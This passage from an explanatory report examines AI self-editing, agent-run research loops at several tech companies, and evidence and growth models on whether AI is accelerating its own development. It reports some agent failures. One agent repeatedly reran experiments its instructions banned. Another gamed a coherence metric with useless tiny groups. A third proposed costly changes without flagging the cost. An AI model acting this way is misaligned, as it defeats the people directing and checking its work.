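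The model's ability did matter. The 2-billion-weight model in the same family made no edits, and the 4- and 9-billion-weight models damaged themselves by adding random noise, though the 4-billion one reversed its edits. The largest model could partly repair a copy of itself after the researchers had filled eight rows of one matrix with noise. It found the faulty matrix and limited its extreme values, but it also changed 19 healthy matrices. Accuracy rose from 0% to 33%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Its repair to the faulty matrix alone would have raised accuracy to 55%.

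The gains from separate fixes for the same fault don't necessarily add together. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) used ordinary training to find another small edit that stops Qwen3.5-0.8B from looping, then combined it with Astra's. One test score rose from 41.0% to 43.8%, and another fell from 44.8% to 40.4%. Once one edit has stopped most of the loops, the next has fewer left to fix.

Ling and colleagues tested most directly whether a model's improvements to itself build on one another. They had Qwen3.5-0.8B propose an edit to its own weights. A fixed program kept the edit if the model then solved more practice problems, and the edited model proposed the next one. The best runs raised the model's MATH-500 score from 7.0% to 32.2% over many rounds. But those were the luckiest of many runs, so they also followed some that they had picked in advance. Over eight further rounds, one of these gained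 three points on MATH-500, one ended where it started, and one fell from 28.4% to 23.4%.

In another version, the original model did all the editing and only the problem-solving copy changed. This version did about as well on average, so being edited hadn't made the model a better editor. Random edits under the same rules matched it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but not on the harder MATH-500. The model mostly changed whichever weights came first in the list, and the reasons it gave often made no sense (one was, in full, "The cost of one chair is $11.").

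A model that small may be too weak for the job, and its main fault was unusually easy to repair. The 27-billion-weight model is a better candidate because it could measure its own internal states and test its ideas. The missing experiment would have the edited version of this model run the next session and, for comparison, give the original model the same weights to edit and the same number of test runs.

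## What happened when companies ran the loop for weeks?

The self-editing agents in the last section worked on benchmarks. Several companies have run agents for weeks or months on real products, mostly recommenders, such as those ByteDance and Yandex Music train on live data. These agents didn't improve the language models they ran on, but the runs show how the loop works when one experiment takes hours or days, the real goal is hard to measure, and notes have to stay useful for months.

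Companies test a recommender in two ways. An offline test checks whether the model would have predicted what customers did in the past. A live test, or A/B test, shows the new version to one random group of customers and the old version to another. Offline tests are faster and cheaper, but a model that does better on old records doesn't always do better with customers.

### Amazon's book recommendations

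*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks and more than 220 experiments in which agents applied Karpathy's autoresearch method to two parts of Amazon's book recommender.

One part is a model that looks for books a customer might buy next. It turns each book into a list of 128 numbers, and books with similar lists should appeal to the same customers. To score the model, the evaluator takes a book a customer bought, finds the six most similar books, and checks whether the customer's next purchase is among them. The share of successes is called Recall@6. Four engineer-weeks of manual work had raised it to 3.79%.

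An experiment on this model took 9 to 19 hours on several graphics chips and cost hundreds of dollars, so mistakes were expensive. The system therefore used three agents:

1. The Researcher writes a complete training script. It sees the best script so far, summaries of recent experiments, and a file of instructions and findings that carries over from run to run.
2. The Code Fixer rewrites the script before it runs, to remove errors that would waste the experiment.
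3. The Criticizer steps in only when the best score has risen by less than 8% over five experiments. It writes two to five sentences suggesting a different direction, and the suggestion lapses after the next success.

A new script replaces the old one if it beats the best score by a set margin. The agents can't change the evaluator. The table shows the best score at each stage of the project.

| Stage | Best Recall@6 | Compared with manual work |
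|---|---|---|
| Manual work | 3.79% | 1.00× |
| Researcher, changing only settings and model design | 3.73% | 0.98× |
| Researcher, rewriting the whole script | 4.17% | 1.10× |
| Researcher and Code Fixer | 5.48% | 1.45× |
| Researcher, Code Fixer and Criticizer | 6.90% | 1.82× |

These rows are successive stages of one project, so they don't measure what each agent contributed. Later stages started with the findings of earlier ones and might have gone further even without a new agent. There is some separate evidence for the Code Fixer, which corrected 14 errors in its first script, including one that would have left seven of eight chips idle for more than ten hours.

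The Criticizer helped most after the Researcher had spent several experiments recombining features that an earlier step had already compressed. It attributed the problem to the model's input and told the Researcher to describe directly which books people buy together. Recall@6 then rose from 5.48% to 5.98% in three experiments, about a third of the gap between the last two rows. The rest came from later experiments that built on the same idea.

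The 6.90% was also a lucky result. When the researchers tested the same model on purchases from 11 different dates, it averaged 6.18%, with a standard deviation of 0.28 points. The 6.90% was the highest of the 11 and was 2.6 standard deviations above the average, while the highest of 11 results would typically be about 1.6 above it. The average is still 63% better than the manual result, but it comes from offline tests, and Amazon's live tests were still under way.

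The agents also solved a problem nobody had given them. The model relied on records of which books people buy together, and these covered only about 17% of the books. During an experiment on something else, the Researcher noticed the gap and added a way to place the remaining books using only their text, which made 5.8 times as many books available to the recommender. Chandran and colleagues point out that the agent could spot the gap only because its instructions happened to include statistics on the data.

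### Cheap experiments and a weaker baseline

The other part of the project gives each book a code with several levels, like a shelf mark in a library. Books that share the first part of the code form a broad group, and books that share the first two parts form a narrower one. The main score, called weighted coherence, measures how similar the books in each group are:

0.5 × L1 + 0.3 × L2 + 0.2 × L3

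where L1, L2 and L3 are the average similarities within groups at the first three levels. A single agent changed the settings and the model's design. Each experiment took between 6 and 52 minutes on one chip and cost about 1/760 as much as one on the next-purchase model.

Weighted coherence rose from 0.348 to 0.735 over more than 150 experiments. The first phase brought it to 0.691, which was 89% of the total gain. On the next-purchase model, an agent with the same freedom to change settings and design had ended slightly below the manual result. Much of the difference probably comes from the starting points, since people had spent two to three days on the grouping model and four engineer-weeks on the next-purchase model.

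The difference in cost also affects which safeguards make sense. Suppose an experiment costs $760 on the next-purchase model and $1 on the grouping model, and 18% of experiments on each fail because of avoidable errors. A check that catches all these errors would be worth up to $137 per experiment on the next-purchase model and 18 cents on the grouping model. Amazon therefore used the Code Fixer only on the next-purchase model. On the grouping model, the system undid changes that went wrong.

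### Five ways the Amazon runs went wrong

Chandran and colleagues identify five recurring failures. Four appeared in both systems, and the fifth, metric fixation, appeared only in the grouping model, which had several competing goals.

| Failure | An incident | Amazon's response |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile infrastructure | Eleven experiments in a row failed because the evaluator couldn't process a larger batch within ten minutes | Code Fixer, or undoing bad changes |
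| Memory decay | The agent tried training for 100 passes at least six times, though its instructions said not to | A file of findings that carries over between runs |
| Stagnation | Five experiments in a row tweaked one design and stayed within 0.008 of the same score | Criticizer, or a person between runs |
| Ignoring cost | The agent proposed a model that needed far more chip memory without mentioning the expense | Code Fixer catches some cases; planning by cost remains unsolved |
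| Metric fixation | The agent raised coherence by splitting books into groups too small to be useful | Limits, extra metrics and human checks |

Writing a lesson down isn't always enough. The agent kept repeating the 100-pass experiments despite the rule in its file, arguing each time that the circumstances had changed. A flat ban isn't ideal either, because the agent might have been right on some later occasion. A more reliable design has ordinary code compare each proposal with past failures before training starts. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes such a system at the Chinese games company NetEase, in which agents suggest experiments and a program blocks those that the stored results rule out.

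Metric fixation is harder to fix. The agent made its groups of books more coherent by creating ever more of them, until many at the deeper levels held a single book, which made them hard to browse. The researchers capped the number of levels and added measures of genre and group size, but none of the 15 runs then met all three targets. The researchers concluded that the targets conflicted and dealt with the problem in a separate step after the model. The agent couldn't have added that step, because it was allowed to change only the model.

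Chandran and colleagues estimate that the agents saved about eight engineer-weeks. This is probably too high, because it counts the agents' failed and repeated experiments as work that an engineer would otherwise have done.

### Meta's playbooks

*Auto-RecSys* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta's agents run experiments in which training can take days. The agents test several ideas in parallel on different servers. They can all read the same notes, so if one crashes, a new agent can continue its experiment.

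Ideas come from researchers, recent papers, and the agents' own analysis of the model. The agents check each idea against past results to avoid repeats and combine changes that helped separately. They then rank the ideas by expected gain, difficulty, risk and novelty.

Each model has a playbook, a text file that the agent reads at the start of every session. It lists the files to edit, the commands to run and the job settings that work. It also lists "dead ends", which are past errors with their causes and fixes, written as instructions beginning "DO NOT". For example, after three jobs failed on one generation of graphics chips, the playbook directed later agents to use a different generation.

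Li and colleagues at Meta followed 31 experiments on one model and counted the steps agents took to recover from operational failures, such as a wrong hardware setting. They didn't count debugging new ideas, since a playbook can't prevent those bugs. The average fell from 4.0 per experiment at the start to 1.3 during experiments 5 to 20. Then Meta changed the baseline, the standard version of the model that new ideas have to beat. The next five experiments all needed repairs, and the average returned to about its starting level. In the last six experiments it fell to 0.5.

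There was no comparison with agents working without the playbook, so other improvements at Meta could explain some of the decline. The relapse is good evidence that the playbook mattered, because it came when the playbook's job settings no longer fitted the new baseline. Individual types of error also tended to disappear once the playbook covered them. The final average of 0.5 fixes per experiment is less certain, because all three fixes came from one of the six experiments, and one more bad run could have doubled it.

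The new baseline also made old research results unreliable. Agents retried changes that had improved the previous version, and six in a row failed. After the sixth, an agent concluded that the new baseline already captured the signals these changes had supplied, and the agents moved on to other ideas. Some of the six original improvements may have been due to chance. A note that a change "helps" is safe to use only if it also identifies the model version. Meta's agents update the playbooks on their own judgment, without a separate check that new entries agree with older ones.

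Researchers used to spend hours or days of attention on each idea. This fell to minutes, with humans reviewing the idea and the code, and Li and colleagues estimate that researchers can now handle more than a dozen ideas with the attention one used to need. The Meta run is evidence that agents can keep the loop going with little help, but not that the loop found better algorithms, because Li and colleagues don't report how much the recommenders improved.

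### YouTube's two loops

Google tested its agents' changes on live users. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that share a journal of every experiment and its offline and live results.

The offline agent wakes every five minutes to propose changes, start training jobs and score the results. It takes on different roles for the optimizer, the model's design and the reward, which defines what the model should aim for. It compares versions of the optimizer and the design by their prediction error. That doesn't work for the reward, because changing the reward changes what counts as an error. For example, a model trained only to predict clicks will make smaller errors than one trained to predict clicks and satisfaction, because its task is easier. The agent instead judges new rewards by measures such as how well the model's predictions match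 the videos people go on to watch for a long time.

Once a day, the online agent ranks all the candidates and runs live tests of the best few. It ends tests of versions that have dropped out of the top group and writes the live results into the journal. The offline agent can then avoid changes that look good offline but fail with users.

The table shows the changes that Google launched. The first figure is the effect on a measure for all of YouTube, and the second is the effect on a measure for the part of the site that Google changed. An asterisk marks results that could be due to chance.

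| Change | Whole of YouTube | Part of the site |
|---|---|---|
| RMSprop optimizer | +0.06% | +0.12% |
| Training four times faster | −0.01%* | +0.06%* |
| Training twice as fast again | +0.01%* | +0.09% |
| Gated layers in the model | +0.06% | +0.14% |
| Refined gates | −0.02%* | +0.12% |
| New reward | +0.05% | +0.17% |
| Tuned reward settings | +0.05% | +0.21% |
| FTRL optimizer, elsewhere on the site | +0.03% | +0.16% |
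| Wide & Deep design, elsewhere on the site | +0.08% | +1.10% |

These gains are small because YouTube's recommender was already highly tuned, but small percentages matter on a service with billions of users. On average, the agents' launches beat 64% of the manual launches from the previous six months on the site-wide measure and 73% on the local one, so they were somewhat better than a typical successful launch by an engineer. The agents also ran around 100 experiments a week, compared with between 1 and 10 for the manual process.

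Running more experiments also makes it more likely that a useless change will look like an improvement by chance. The site-wide gain from the tuned reward settings is about 2.8 standard errors above zero. A useless change would reach that about once in 390 tests, which is reassuring for one test but less so after hundreds. Many of the 100 weekly experiments never reach live users, so the risk is smaller than it would be if all of them did, but Wang and colleagues don't correct for it.

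The successful changes mostly applied known techniques to models that hadn't used them before, much as weight averaging was new to the spam filter. RMSprop and Wide & Deep are both about ten years old or older, and the gated layers resemble an existing design. The tuned reward is an example of what persistence can add. Engineers had tried for months to find settings that improved both measures, and the online agent found some in two weeks by adjusting four numbers.

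Google also ran one of the clearer tests of whether stored results help. Agents tried to improve the optimizer in six runs of 70 ideas each. Those given the full history of earlier experiments, sorted by score, averaged −0.84 on a standardised scale where lower is better, compared with 1.05 for those given no history. The uncertainty ranges don't overlap. A smaller Gemini model with the full history scored 0.85, almost as badly as the larger model without any, so the model's ability mattered as well as the history.

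### Do the gains keep coming?

In AgentX-Model, a system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, agents build new experiments on earlier ones, so its records show whether progress speeds up. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (Yang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports 636 completed experiments over about 25 days. Of these, 560 beat the company's baseline, but most of them started from a model that already did. Once agents have found one good model, nearly all models built from it will beat the old baseline, even if the new changes add nothing.

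Few new models passed the harder test of beating all their ancestors. In Kuaishou's busiest setting, 7 of the 77 experiments that refined an earlier model passed, as did 5 of the 120 that combined earlier models. Over 16 days and 432 valid results, the best score rose quickly at first, then gained only 0.000185 after the sixth day. Scores from two runs of the same code differ by more than ten times that amount, so the late gain may be entirely due to chance.

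Choosing experiments more cleverly didn't help much either. Yang and colleagues replayed the records and let different methods pick which past experiment to run next. In the busiest setting, picking at random found better models on average than two of the three methods that used an agent. This doesn't mean judgment is useless, because all the candidates came from earlier agents and people, who had already discarded many bad ideas. In one smaller setting, an agent with full freedom to choose reached the best result after about 11 picks, while random choice needed 18.

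Some of the progress that NetEase's agents recorded may not have been real. Zhang and colleagues examined several months of logs containing 1,586 completed evaluations, from which the system adopted about 70 changes. It could adopt a change after a single run that beat the current version by a small margin, and a rule requiring larger gains when scores were noisy was switched off. Any change that scored higher by luck then became part of the code that all later experiments started from. Zhang and colleagues call this the "KEEP ratchet", and they can't tell how much of the apparent progress it explains.

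People chose which of NetEase's changes went to live tests, and this kept most of these errors from reaching customers. The process led to nine launches, eight of which raised viewing time by 1.0% to 1.7% in live tests. Zhang and colleagues don't give margins of error.

Kuaishou's earlier system, *AgentX*, is the strongest evidence of acceleration. *AgentX* (2026) reports that over three weeks, the number of experiments running at once rose from 15 to 60 and weekly launchable results rose from 2 to 5. Its developers call this compounding. But three weeks is short, and new tools tend to improve quickly while users fix the first problems. Launchable results also grew more slowly than experiments, 2.5-fold compared with 4-fold.

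### From a paper to a launch

Only some of these systems read research. *AgentX* adds new papers to its knowledge base every day, and a separate study with it followed papers all the way to a launch:

1. Agents reproduced the methods of 113 papers and ranked them.
2. They combined parts of the best ones into 214 new experiments, of which 180 finished.
3. On public datasets, 104 beat a simplified version of Kuaishou's own model.
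4. The company tested 22 with live users, and 5 did better than the existing version.
5. Two passed the final review, and together they raised the time people spent on live streams by 0.865%.

This covers every step from reading to adoption, with people deciding what to launch. The offline results overstate success, since 58% of finished experiments beat the simplified baseline but only 23% of those tested live did better.

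Papers were less useful where the existing model was already good. In Kuaishou's most heavily optimised setting, none of the 7 experiments based on papers beat the baseline, while 5 of the 15 based on the agents' findings elsewhere in the company did. With so few experiments, a gap this large would arise by chance about 11% of the time, but it makes sense that lessons from similar data transfer better than lessons from a public benchmark.

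*EvoRec* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring what reading adds. The system, from Alibaba's international business, runs for up to 50 rounds. In each round, one agent searches arXiv and technical blogs and proposes a change, and another writes the code. Every five rounds, a third agent turns the results into general rules, such as when to use harder training examples. The researchers also ran the system with parts removed. The table shows Recall@10 on the company's own data. This works like Amazon's measure but with ten items. The starting model scored 0.0547.

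| Version | Recall@10 | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.0571 | 100% |
| No papers or blogs | 0.0562 | 63% |
| No updates to the rules | 0.0559 | 50% |
| No record of past experiments | 0.0551 | 17% |

Reading therefore helped, but remembering past experiments helped more. Mu and colleagues give one figure per version and don't report how much results vary between runs, so the exact shares are uncertain. In a seven-day live test, the evolved model raised advertising revenue by 1.85% and the click rate by 1.02%.

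The most helpful changes were again fairly standard. The largest single gain came from training on harder examples, an idea that came from one of the system's own rules rather than directly from a paper.

### What people still did

People chose what to measure in all these systems, and most companies also kept control over launches.

| Company | People decided | Agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Metrics, major changes of direction for the grouping model, live testing | Wrote and ran the experiments |
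| Meta | Which ideas to run and whether the code was sound, except in autonomous mode | Proposed ideas, ran jobs, fixed failures, analysed results |
| YouTube | The initial research idea, the live measures, the final review | Proposed changes, trained models, ran live tests |
| NetEase | Goals, offline tests, which versions went live | Did everything from reading to a packaged candidate |
| Kuaishou | Goals, approval of ideas and exceptions | Wrote code, ran offline and live tests, recorded lessons |

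The choice of measure matters most, because an agent given the wrong measure will efficiently optimise it. Engineers chose the live measures used to judge YouTube's agent, even though the agent could rewrite the model's reward. At Kuaishou, one model ranked videos better but overestimated how viewers would respond to them. People reviewing the business results noticed the problem, and the agents' next experiments aimed to fix it.

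Human changes of direction weren't always right. On Amazon's grouping model, people first told the agent to use only the books' content, and coherence fell from 0.692 to 0.633. They then added data on customers' behaviour, which led to the best result, 0.735. On the next-purchase model, the Criticizer redirected the work automatically. Chandran and colleagues argue that agents need an outside push to leave a promising but exhausted idea, although another agent can evidently provide it.

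*RecSys Factory* (2026) describes a more cautious system, which limits agents to particular decisions within an otherwise fixed process. The system ran in three lines of business for 78 days. The paper reports large gains in two of the three, but only as ranges across groups of users, without margins of error for each group.

*AgentX* shows that companies can get more launchable results by giving up some human judgment. Its agents turned 2.7% of their ideas into launchable results, compared with 5.1% for an engineer. But each agent worker handled so many more ideas that it produced 1.1 launchable results a week, compared with an engineer's 0.08. Some of these results could be luck. Of the 100 ideas the company tested with live users, 10 succeeded. If a useless change passes such a test 2.5% of the time, about 2 of the 10 would be false successes.

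### Who improved the loop

Recursive improvement also requires changes to the improvement procedure, and people made most of those changes. Amazon's first design had a Reviewer that described errors for the Researcher to fix. It returned unreadable replies 14 times in a row, so the human researchers replaced it with the Code Fixer.

Agents made some changes too. At Meta, the background agents that watched long training jobs kept failing after three to five hours because each check added text until their context windows were full. One agent worked out the cause, wrote a replacement that starts fresh for each check, and submitted the code.

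In *AgentX*, agents also rewrite other agents' instructions. One agent reads records of past work and describes what went wrong, and another edits the instructions. The system then runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and keeps the edit only if the new version scores better. Over five rounds, the score of an agent that proposes ideas rose from 75% to 98%.

An AI judge gives that score based on how well written and complete the proposals are, and the tasks change every round, so the five scores aren't strictly comparable. Measuring whether the ideas succeed with customers would be a better test, but a slow one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 2.7% to 5.4%, the old and new versions would each have to produce about 830 ideas. At the pace of *AgentX*, which produced 374 ideas in three weeks, producing both sets would take about 13 weeks for a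 single update.

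## Is AI speeding up its own development?

The agents at Amazon, Meta and YouTube worked on recommenders and left their own language models unchanged. At Anthropic and OpenAI, researchers' agents run on the company's own models, so any time the agents save can go into building a better model, which then runs the next agents. Both companies published figures on this in 2026, and METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's. The evidence that AI speeds up the research is fairly strong. It is much less clear whether each speed-up leads to a bigger one, which depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much research a company can do without more chips.

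### What the companies disclose

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Anthropic considers this estimate conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's code. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since line counts measure quantity and not quality.

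In March 2026, 130 employees on Anthropic's research teams estimated how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without AI. The median estimate was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the real figure was somewhat lower, partly because developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic asks every new model to speed up a script that trains a small AI model, without failing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the script is to begin with, so these results don't predict speed-ups in real training runs.

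Anthropic also gave agents an open problem in AI safety, how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% means the strong model does no better than its supervisor, and 100% means it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring rule, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

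The evidence on research judgment is weaker. Anthropic took 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher was about to go down an unproductive path, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. The best model in November 2025 scored 51%. But on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been good, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If a session contained equal numbers of both kinds of moment, the judge would prefer Claude's suggestion about 42% of the time.

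OpenAI found that in mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Running time is a poor measure of results, because an agent can spend hours on something a person would have dropped after ten minutes.

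OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. Code was the largest category in January. By August, technical help and experiment monitoring had grown a lot, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a researcher had to step in at least once.

OpenAI says it now has an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. By March 2028 it wants to have an automated researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at the RAND Corporation conclude that no disclosed system yet sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. They add that companies don't systematically report how much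 of their research AI does, or how much of a model's improvement came from AI's ideas.

### Eight times the code, but how much more research?

Speeding up one part of a job moves the delay to another part. Computer scientists call the limit Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share p of the work k times as fast, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

If AI did 80% of the work ten times as fast, the whole job would go 3.6 times as fast. Even if that 80% took no time, the job would go only five times as fast. Anthropic has already run into this kind of limit, because people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

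Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, points out that a strict bottleneck would also limit how much code engineers write. Suppose engineers spend half their time coding, and every project needs a fixed amount of coding and a fixed amount of other work. Instant coding would let them finish at most twice as many projects, and so write at most twice as much code. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much, so some of the extra code must come from work they would otherwise have skipped. Anthropic gives an example from April 2026, when Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. Such fixes are useful, but nobody was otherwise going to do that work, so the estimate overstates how much sooner the next model will arrive.

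### METR's estimate

METR tried to measure the progress itself. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an investigation that ran from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, internal surveys, and interviews with about 15 employees.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. From all the evidence, METR's staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

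*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, which could partly explain the difference. If that growth was a quarter below the industry's, a true acceleration of 1.4 would look like 1.9.

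Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that adding Anthropic's newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than is ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give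 it free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. For example, if the pace doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without that help. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. METR is confident that Anthropic's acceleration didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used to train its models.

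Research also uses computing power to run experiments. Tadepalli argues that this changes the answer. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

pace of software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is research labour, by people or AI, and C is the computing power for experiments. If AI doubles L and the company also doubles C, the pace doubles. Doubling L alone would have raised it by only 46% (2^0.55 ≈ 1.46), so AI's help accounts for less than half of the gain. Tadepalli expects companies to buy more chips when AI gives them more ideas to test, and concludes that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration is below 50%. One can object that AI deserves some credit for the chips too, if the company bought them because its agents could use them. For regulation the distinction matters, since a government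 could limit chips for experiments more easily than it could limit how much researchers use AI. Tadepalli's result favours such limits.

The same formula suggests that employees exaggerate their productivity gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff who used the most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. With a fixed C, a 12-fold rise in labour would make progress 3.9 times as fast, well above METR's estimate. Doubling the pace takes only a 3.5-fold rise. The answers came from informal polls, and METR finds them hard to interpret.

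A similar acceleration has happened with little help from AI. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Claude was then writing only a few percent of Anthropic's code, so a new training method is the more likely cause. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so the doubling METR found comes on top of that earlier acceleration. Another new method could also have contributed to the latest acceleration.

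Both indexes also rely on tasks with clear answers, which are the easiest to train on. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to check. The shadow evaluations showed the same gap, since agents ran hundreds of experiments without trouble but then settled on weak ideas.

### When would the gains compound?

If AI tools doubled the pace of research and then stopped improving, progress would continue at twice the old speed without accelerating further. The gains compound only if better models speed up research enough to more than offset ideas getting harder to find.

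Economists' models of research make this precise. Let S be the quality of the algorithms, meaning how much a given number of chips can achieve with them, and let E be the research effort. Then

growth rate of S = a · E^λ · S^(−β)

where a is a constant. The exponent λ is the return to effort. If λ = 1, twice the effort gives twice the pace, and if people duplicate each other's work, λ is lower. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β = 1, every doubling of S halves the pace that the same effort can achieve.

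Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When S doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research, so E grows in proportion to S. The formula becomes

growth rate of S = a · S^(λ − β)

The growth rate of S rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. With λ = 1 and β = 2, each doubling of S halves the growth rate, so the next doubling takes twice as long. With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes 13% less time. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

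| | λ = 1, β = 2 | λ = 1, β = 1 | λ = 1, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 12 months | 6 months | 5.2 months |
| Five doublings in total | 15.5 years | 2.5 years | 23 months |
| Ten doublings in total | 511 years | 5 years | 35 months |

In the first column, AI does all the research and progress still becomes very slow, so full automation doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion. In the last column, the doubling times never add up to more than about 46 months, however many doublings follow, so the formula gives infinitely good algorithms in under four years. Real algorithms can't get infinitely good, so β must eventually rise.

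The philosopher Toby Ord shows that such runaway growth is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest, because the time for one trip around the loop must shrink rapidly towards zero. In the last column, the fourteenth doubling would have to take less than a month, which leaves little time to train, test and release a model. Ord also describes how a loop could keep accelerating, with growth faster than exponential, without ever becoming infinite.

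Researchers can't measure λ and β directly, but they can roughly estimate the ratio between them from past progress. If algorithms improved at a steady pace while research effort grew, the extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty, so λ/β equals the growth rate of S divided by the growth rate of E. Suppose algorithms became three times as good each year while the number of researchers doubled. The ratio would be log 3 / log 2, or about 1.6, and the gains would compound. But if computing power for experiments also grew fivefold each year, total effort would grow about threefold under Greenblatt's weights, and the ratio would fall to 1.0. These growth rates are invented, but they show that a reasonable change in what counts as effort can alter the conclusion.

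### The limits of a fixed number of chips

The formula holds the number of chips fixed to test whether better algorithms alone could keep the loop going. It also assumes that research needs only the chips that run AI researchers, but experiments to test the researchers' ideas need chips too.

If the 0.55 from Greenblatt's formula applies to the AI researchers, and the computing power for experiments stays fixed, effort grows only as S^0.55. The exponent in the case with β = 0.8 is then 0.55 − 0.8 = −0.25, so the loop slows down instead of speeding up. Each doubling takes 19% longer than the one before, rather than 13% less time as in the earlier calculation.

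Better algorithms might also reduce the compute that experiments need, which would restore some of the feedback. Karpathy's proposal to test ideas on small models first is one way to do this, though the final full-size tests would still need a lot of chips. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks diminish. It also cites compute as a reason for caution about its own figures. Each experimenter ran more experiments in August than in any month since January 2025, but the company also had far more computing power by then.

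Companies buy more chips every year, which can keep progress fast even if the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself. This growth depends on money, factories and electricity, and would slow when they ran short.

METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data, and the computing power for training and experiments, and found no evidence of any that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. Its staff aren't confident in this, because their view of several bottlenecks changed as they received more information.

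### Is the loop too weak?

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, expects very rapid progress but no runaway loop. In an essay for the blog Noahpinion, he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, with each improvement leading to another at least as large. At a fifth of the required strength, an improvement worth 10 points would lead to another 2 points, then 0.4, and so on, totaling 12.5. In the growth model, the loop becomes self-sustaining when λ equals β.

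Naam also argues that benchmarks make AI look closer to independent research than it is. Without human help, OpenAI's models completed 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, their success rate was 80% on research tasks that would take a person roughly 15 minutes. Naam extrapolates that GPT-5.6 Sol has the same success rate on software benchmark tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long. The *AI 2027* scenario had forecast about 11 hours for July 2026.

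An agent that usually succeeds at short tasks may still need help with long projects. If a project consisted of ten tasks in a row, each with an 86% chance of success, the agent would complete all ten without help only 22% of the time. The rate would be higher if the agent could notice and repair its own mistakes. Naam acknowledges that the benchmark tasks and OpenAI's tasks aren't the same. Researchers may also step in because it is quicker than waiting or because the goal has changed, so an intervention doesn't necessarily mean the agent would have failed.

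AI could speed up its own development without agents that work alone. METR's sources said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger role. Naam notes that an Anthropic chart shows AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of research tasks but completing none by itself. Both observations are consistent with a feedback loop that includes people and still gets faster with every model.

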